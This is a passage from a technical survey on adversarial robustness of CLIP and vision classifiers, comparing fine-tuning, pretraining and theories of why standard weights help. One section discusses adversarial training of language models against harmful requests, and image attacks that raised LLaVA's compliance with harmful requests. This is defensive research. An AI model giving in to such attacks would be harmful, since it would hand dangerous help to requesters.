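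Better pretraining data must account for some of the gap. A standard CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M dataset classified 89.6% of the car images correctly, 12 percentage points more than OpenAI's model of the same size. But clean accuracy can't explain most of the difference in robustness, because under attack FARE kept only a fifth of its clean accuracy on Cars, while ΔCLIP kept 96%.

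By a rough estimate, ΔCLIP's training used about 1.5 times as much compute as CLIP's standard pretraining and FARE's fine-tuning together, a smaller gap than the number of adversarial images suggests. A pass on a 112-pixel image takes roughly a quarter of the computation of one on a 224-pixel image. Converted to 224-pixel passes, ΔCLIP's three stages took about 7.3 billion and the standard run for its text encoder perhaps another 2.1 billion, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's pretraining. The estimate also allows for ΔCLIP's larger network. It suggests that smaller images and fewer attack steps can bring the compute for adversarial pretraining close to the compute used in the original standard run.

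For someone who already has CLIP's weights, fine-tuning still takes hundreds of times less compute. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the data, researchers would have to train a standard ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B and then fine-tune it adversarially on the same images, ideally testing several fine-tuning lengths. Wang, Xie and colleagues don't include such a model in their tables.

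### Fine-tuning on web images

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) test part of this explanation in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* by changing the data and the loss while keeping the adversarial phase short. They argue that training on ImageNet labels departs too far from CLIP's pretraining. Because OpenAI never released CLIP's data, the researchers sampled one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, slightly fewer images than ImageNet has. They fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked versions of these images with the contrastive loss and kept the text encoder frozen.

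Xing and colleagues optimize all the perturbations in a batch together, because their loss compares every image with every caption, whereas TeCoA attacks each image separately. Web captions are noisy, and attacks based on them can distort the embeddings, so Xing and colleagues add two penalties. The first, which mainly improves clean accuracy, keeps an attacked image's embedding close to that of the unmodified image and to the original encoder's embedding of the same attacked image. The second, which mainly improves robustness, does the same for the image's similarities to the captions.

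They report better results than earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 datasets, and performance improved steadily as they added web data. These results support the view that ImageNet's narrow range of images limits TeCoA and FARE. They don't show how much of the gap to ΔCLIP a short fine-tuning phase can close, because the method is compared only with other fine-tuning methods.

Most of this literature takes fine-tuning for granted. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes it as cost-effective and adversarial pretraining as computationally intensive. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also fine-tunes on ImageNet and reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Such small budgets are common. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses a light setting with two attack steps at 1/255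 and a stronger one with ten steps at 2/255. Results from these settings can't be compared with ΔCLIP's tests at 4/255, because a network that is fairly robust at 1/255 can fail almost completely at 4/255. The original TeCoA network's robust accuracy on ImageNet, for example, fell from 35.8% to 3.4% between those two budgets.

### A weak first phase and a short strong one

Adversarial pretraining takes less compute if the attack is weak at first. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) train first on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. They tested this with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, using 200 epochs in the first phase and about 20 in the second. They measured robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

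| First phase | Second phase | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 112 pixels | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| One step, 112 pixels | Three steps, 224 pixels | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Three steps, 112 pixels | Three steps, 224 pixels | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| One step, 224 pixels | Three steps, 224 pixels | 75.5% | 54.5% |

In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, the second phase added 13 points of robust accuracy, much more than spending the same compute on a longer first phase. Strengthening the first-phase attack from one step to three made no difference to the final robustness, so that phase may not need an attack at all. They did not test this by running standard training on the small images. Removing the attack would save only about a quarter of the total compute by the usual count, since a single attack step on small images is already fast.

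Wang, Li and colleagues scaled the recipe to a network with a billion parameters. The first phase used over five billion images, and the later, stronger phases used fewer than 50 million. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record, with about 12 times the compute. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more compute. The result supports using a short, strong adversarial phase after long pretraining, but the checkpoint entering that phase was already partly robust.

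### Language models and harmful requests

An attacker can also change the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs adversarial fine-tuning too. It uses a text version of FARE's loss, which keeps the embedding of an altered sentence close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. Text is harder to handle in training because a token, the word or word fragment that a language model takes as input, can't change by a small amount. A program has to try many replacements, each of which takes computation.

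Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). A language model converts each token into an embedding, and gradients show how to change that embedding to make a harmful answer more likely, much as they do for pixels. The method changes the embeddings within a small limit and trains the model to refuse anyway, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it useful. With about ten attack steps, an update takes roughly 11 times as many passes as a standard one. Training against searched-for token replacements takes orders of magnitude more, and the whole run is tiny compared with pretraining. The models also became more resistant to several attacks that use real text.

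Resistance to harmful requests differs from robust accuracy on images. An image has one correct label, and the attacker must stay within a fixed perturbation budget. Someone seeking harmful help from a chatbot can rewrite the whole request, and a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is harmful. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the test means little without a measure of how well the chatbot handles harmless requests. Wang, Xie and colleagues make a similar point about image attacks on LLaVA, noting that a model that ignores the image and produces irrelevant text also resists the attack.

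In a small experiment, Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests together with an image. With an unmodified image, the original model complied with 12 requests, the version with a TeCoA encoder with 14, and the version with a FARE encoder with 13. Under an attack on the image at 16/255, the counts were 24, 14 and 15. The robust encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect at that budget, but they didn't make LLaVA more likely to refuse when the image was unmodified. At 64/255, both robust versions complied with 23 requests. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

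Adversarial training can also be used during instruction tuning. Wang, Xie and colleagues perturbed images so that LLaVA predicted the wrong next word, and trained it to give the right answer regardless. The model collapsed completely when they started from standard CLIP. When they started from ΔCLIP, accuracy on questions about images rose from 41.1% to 52.4% under an attack at 8/255, though clean accuracy fell by about five points. They report the collapse in one sentence without giving settings, so a gentler schedule might still have worked with standard CLIP.

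For text-only models, the closest comparison with adversarial pretraining is in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), where Liu, Cheng and colleagues introduced a method called ALUM. They perturbed embeddings during pretraining from random weights, during further pretraining of an existing model, and during fine-tuning. Even their run from random weights began with standard training, so it was delayed adversarial training. They tested models such as BERT, which don't hold conversations, on language-understanding tasks that included questions written to mislead models. No published study seems to compare adversarial fine-tuning with adversarial pretraining for resistance to harmful requests. That comparison would be hard to set up because a model has to learn to answer requests before it can learn which ones to refuse.

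## Why standard weights help, and why they can hinder

Adversarial training from standard weights worked better than training from random weights in all six of Singh and colleagues' ImageNet networks, even though a standard image classifier gets nearly every attacked image wrong. On small datasets with new classes, however, it sometimes failed almost completely. Researchers have offered several explanations for the benefit. Each has consequences for the switch point, the learning rate and the move to new tasks, so the results so far can test them.

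### Is early training the same with and without attacks?

If the first epochs teach a network the same thing either way, attacks in those epochs waste compute. Li and colleagues tested this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one image affects the network's output for another. For an output $f$ and weights $\theta$, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

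A small gradient step on image $x$ changes the output for $x'$ by about $-\eta\,K(x,x')\,\partial L/\partial f(x)$, so the kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how strongly a correction to one image affects the other. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the network behaves like a linear model, and training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features. If the kernel changes, the network is learning new features.

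They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with standard training and three forms of adversarial training. After every epoch they calculated the kernel for 500 images, averaged over the classes, and compared kernels with the distance

$$\mathrm{KD}(K_1, K_2) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^{\top}K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, so it is zero when they differ only in scale. In every run, the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs and then hardly changed until the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. Until then, standard and adversarial runs had nearly the same kernel. After the cut, the kernels changed sharply and became less similar.

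Two networks can have similar kernels and still differ, so this result supports starting with standard training less strongly than it seems to. In Gupta and colleagues' delayed runs, robust accuracy stayed near zero until the switch to adversarial training, while the fully adversarial run was already gaining robustness. This kernel distance doesn't capture whatever separates the two networks at that stage.

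Li and colleagues did find a clear difference between training methods when they calculated kernels on attacked images. This probably explains why Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), who used attacked images, had concluded that adversarial training leads to a different kernel. Li and colleagues also found that the effective rank, which roughly counts how many directions contribute to a kernel, was higher for the robust networks during the first 100 epochs.

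The distance formula can easily hide such a difference because the largest eigenvalues dominate it. For example, two hypothetical kernels could share the same eigenvectors and each have one eigenvalue of 100, with the other 499 all equal to 0.1 in the first kernel and 0.2 in the second. Their distance would be about 0.0002, but their effective ranks would be 15 and 45.

The timing doesn't fit very well either. If the runs were interchangeable until epoch 100, a switch at epoch 90 should not have lowered robust accuracy, but it did. A switch at epoch 110, when the kernels had started to diverge, lowered it no more than a switch at epoch 100, and the large drop came only at the second learning-rate cut. The learning rate that remains after the switch therefore seems to matter more than when the kernels diverge.

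Li and colleagues also found that delayed runs with a small kernel distance from the fully adversarial run had similar accuracy, while a late switch gave a larger distance and lower accuracy. This suggests a link between kernel distance and accuracy, but a large distance doesn't imply a worse network. In their appendix, two networks whose random initial weights came from different distributions ended with clearly different kernels and nearly the same accuracy.

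The kernel argument implies that a converged checkpoint should be a poor starting point, because its standard kernel has already diverged from the adversarial one. But Singh and colleagues got good results from such checkpoints by raising the learning rate again. The argument also does not predict the failure on the car dataset, where a sudden switch to adversarial training at epoch 12 of 50 ruined the network although the learning rate was still near its peak. The kernel study covered only networks trained from random weights on the same task throughout, so it may not apply to that case.

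### Features that need cleaning

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that standard training finds useful features but contaminates them slightly, and that adversarial training removes the contamination. Their theory describes an input as

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of $M$ are feature directions at right angles to each other. The entries of $z$ measure how strongly each feature is present. Most are zero because an image contains only a few of the possible features. The last term, $\xi$, is random noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$.

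They train a two-layer network on such data. Each hidden neuron's weights come to consist mainly of one feature, with small amounts of very many others, which they call a dense mixture. On ordinary inputs, the mixture does little harm because few features are present and their contributions partly cancel. But an attacker can add a little of every feature at once, with the signs chosen so that the contributions don't cancel.

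Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 features and an input contains 100 of them, each with strength 0.1 or −0.1. A neuron has weight 1 on its own feature and a mixture of the others, each with weight 0.005. On a clean input, the mixture typically contributes about 0.005, compared with 0.1 from the neuron's own feature. An attack of length 0.05, one twentieth of the input's length, can make the mixture contribute 0.025, five times its typical clean contribution. If many neurons share the mixture, the same attack shifts all of them together. An attack of the same length spread evenly over the 100 features present would change each by only 0.005.

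The main theorem covers standard training followed by adversarial training, which is adversarial fine-tuning. After the first phase, the network classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, but small perturbations fool it. After the second, it resists every perturbation up to the same size, even if the training attack takes only one gradient step. The proof requires a wide network, plenty of data, a very small learning rate and sparse features. It gives the number of updates only as an order of magnitude, so nobody can convert it into epochs, and it doesn't show that starting with standard training works better than adversarial training from random weights.

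Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that simpler models, including linear classifiers and the network's own neural tangent kernel, can't resist perturbations of that size in this setting, however one trains them. A network with a frozen kernel would thus stay vulnerable, which fits the finding that kernels kept changing late in real training runs. The proof also weakens the idea that the long stretch with a nearly constant kernel determines much of the network's robustness.

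To check the theory on CIFAR-10, they trained networks normally, continued with adversarial training and compared each neuron's weights before and after. Purification should leave the direction of the weights largely intact. By their definition, the standard and adversarially trained weights should correlate strongly with each other, for example above 0.8, and weakly with the original random weights, for example below 0.2. Both values are illustrative, not measured. In their experiments, the adversarially trained weights stayed close to the standard ones.

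This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the adversarial stage early. Weights that train for a short time usually stay near where they began, whether or not the training is removing dense mixtures. The evidence would be more convincing if longer adversarial training made the network more robust without moving the weights much further.

Two weight vectors with a correlation of 0.8 are still 37 degrees apart, and one has to move by at least 60% of its length to point in the other's direction. A tiny learning rate may therefore be too low to "clean" the weights, so the poor results Gupta and colleagues got when they switched late and at a low learning rate don't contradict the theory.

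The theory fits the evidence on when to switch to adversarial training fairly well. It implies that standard training has to last long enough for the features to form, and that a fully converged checkpoint should be a good start, as it was on ImageNet. It also fits the failure that Hua and colleagues saw when they froze the standard features and trained only a new output layer on attacked images. If every neuron is partly contaminated, the output layer has no clean ones to rely on, and all the layers have to change a little.

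Two other results fit the theory less well. Croce and Hein gained seven or eight points by going from 16 epochs to 100, but long adversarial phases should add little if a short clean-up is enough. Purification might be slow, or the network might still be learning new robust features. The theory also assumes the same classes in both phases, so it doesn't explain why a Swin transformer should end with 7.7% clean accuracy on aircraft. Its features were good enough for standard fine-tuning, and cleaning them should have preserved most of their value.

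### The shift between training distributions

A third explanation concerns the training data. During adversarial training the attacked images change as the network changes, so every epoch has a slightly different data distribution. Wang and colleagues argue in *Ignition Phase* that a standard phase makes these changes less severe for the network. They use a bound from earlier work by Shi and Liu (2024) on curriculum adversarial training, which raises the strength of the attack in stages:

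$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \bar{R} \;+\; L\cdot\frac{W_1(D_1,D_2)+\dots+W_1(D_{T-1},D_T)}{T} \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

The left side is the final network's expected loss on attacked images. The first term on the right, $\bar{R}$, is the average training loss over $T$ rounds. In the second term, $D_t$ is the data distribution in round $t$, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the input. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far the images would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The last term shrinks as the number of training images $n$ grows. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$.

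After presenting the bound, they argue for standard training by splitting the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. They suggest that standard training brings the features of clean and attacked images closer together. The classifier's inputs would then shift less during the adversarial phase. But they don't derive this step from the bound or report measuring the distances between these features, so the argument only restates their hypothesis in mathematical notation.

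Other measurements suggest the opposite. Under attack, the embeddings of the standard CLIP encoder moved about eleven times as far, in squared distance, as those of the FARE encoder. A standard classifier with 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy must also map attacked images to features that its output layer assigns to another class. Random weights might do no better on this measure, so Wang and colleagues need a comparison of random and standard weights at the start of adversarial training.

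Taken literally, the bound also favours far too much standard training. If each round is an epoch, the distribution doesn't change between standard epochs, so those transitions add nothing to the shift term. Each image moves by at most $\varepsilon$ at the switch to adversarial training, and by at most $2\varepsilon$ between two adversarial epochs. In a run with 99 standard epochs and one adversarial epoch, the shift term can't exceed $L\varepsilon/100$. The average loss would be low too, because clean images are easy to fit. The bound would therefore be lowest for a network with almost no adversarial training. In the paper's experiments, however, robust accuracy began to fall once standard training took up 40% of the run.

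The fault is in an earlier step, which assumes that the loss in the last round is no higher than the average over all rounds. Delayed training can easily break that assumption. If 20 standard epochs have an average loss of 0.3 and 80 adversarial epochs average 1.4, the overall average is 1.18. A final adversarial loss of 1.3 would be above it, even if the loss had fallen steadily throughout the adversarial phase. Robust overfitting can also break the assumption by raising the loss on attacked test images towards the end.

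The bound can't explain why gradual changes helped on new tasks either. If the budget is raised in 25 small steps, the triangle inequality means that the shifts add up to at least as much as one jump between the same two distributions. By the bound, a sudden switch should therefore be at least as good, yet on the car dataset it ruined the network and the gradual increase worked. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found little benefit from a gradual increase. Their curriculum training reached 73.02% clean accuracy and 34.61% under AutoAttack, compared with 72.41% and 36.57% for a sudden switch. The contrast between the two datasets suggests that the amount of data matters more than the total shift, although the CIFAR-10 results are single runs with a weak baseline.

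The bound limits the final error but includes no learning rate or measure of speed, so it doesn't imply faster training. *Ignition Phase* gives a simpler and better argument that doesn't need the bound: a network that already separates the classes gets more useful gradients from attacked images than a randomly initialized one. This would explain why robust accuracy rises quickly after the switch.

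### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the main reason to expect standard weights to be a handicap. It argues that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can alter with tiny changes, which people often don't notice. Nothing in standard training discourages a model from using these patterns, since they raise clean accuracy.

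In their best-known experiment, they used an attack to alter images so that a standard network assigned them to the wrong class. They then labelled the altered images with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. The labels looked incorrect to a person, but the new network classified ordinary test images much better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

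*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* builds a mathematical model on the same distinction between robust features, which resist perturbation, and non-robust features, which don't. In this model, standard training learns mainly the non-robust features, and adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. This makes a standard checkpoint a much less promising starting point than it is under feature purification, where the checkpoint already has the right features and adversarial training only has to remove the mixtures. The two theories reach different conclusions because they assume different data, and real images may well fall somewhere between those assumptions.

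On ImageNet, random weights did clearly worse than a standard checkpoint for the same number of adversarial epochs. If the checkpoint contained mainly fragile features, adversarial training would first have to undo them, and random weights should have done better. So the strong version of the argument is wrong, at least for large datasets. A weaker version, that the checkpoint mixes fragile patterns with edges, shapes and textures that a robust network also needs, is still plausible.

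That version fits the learning-rate results well. Adversarial training quickly makes fragile patterns useless, and the network then needs large enough updates to build on what remains. When the switch came late, at a low learning rate, the updates were too small.

The effect of fragile features is harder to test by varying when training switches from standard to adversarial. A later switch gives these features more time to develop, but in a run of fixed length it also leaves fewer adversarial epochs. Either could explain the losses of one to three points in Li and colleagues' runs. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the adversarial phase at, say, 50 epochs with the same learning rates and putting 0, 50, 100 or 200 standard epochs before it. If robustness fell as the standard phase grew, fragile features would be the likely cause.

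The argument works best for new tasks. To tell similar car models apart, a network may rely on fine details that a small perturbation can erase. A sudden switch to the full perturbation budget makes all these details useless. A gradual increase removes the most fragile ones first and leaves the others to distinguish the classes, which fits the loss curves that Ngnawé and colleagues recorded. This reliance on fine details also explains why robust checkpoints had such a large advantage on aircraft and a smaller one on the everyday objects of Caltech-256, which differ in more obvious ways.

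However, a shortage of data might be enough to cause the collapse, even if fragile features play no special role. Repeating the sudden switch on a subset of CIFAR-10 as small as the car dataset would test this with little compute. If the network recovered, the fine distinctions between car models would be the more likely cause.
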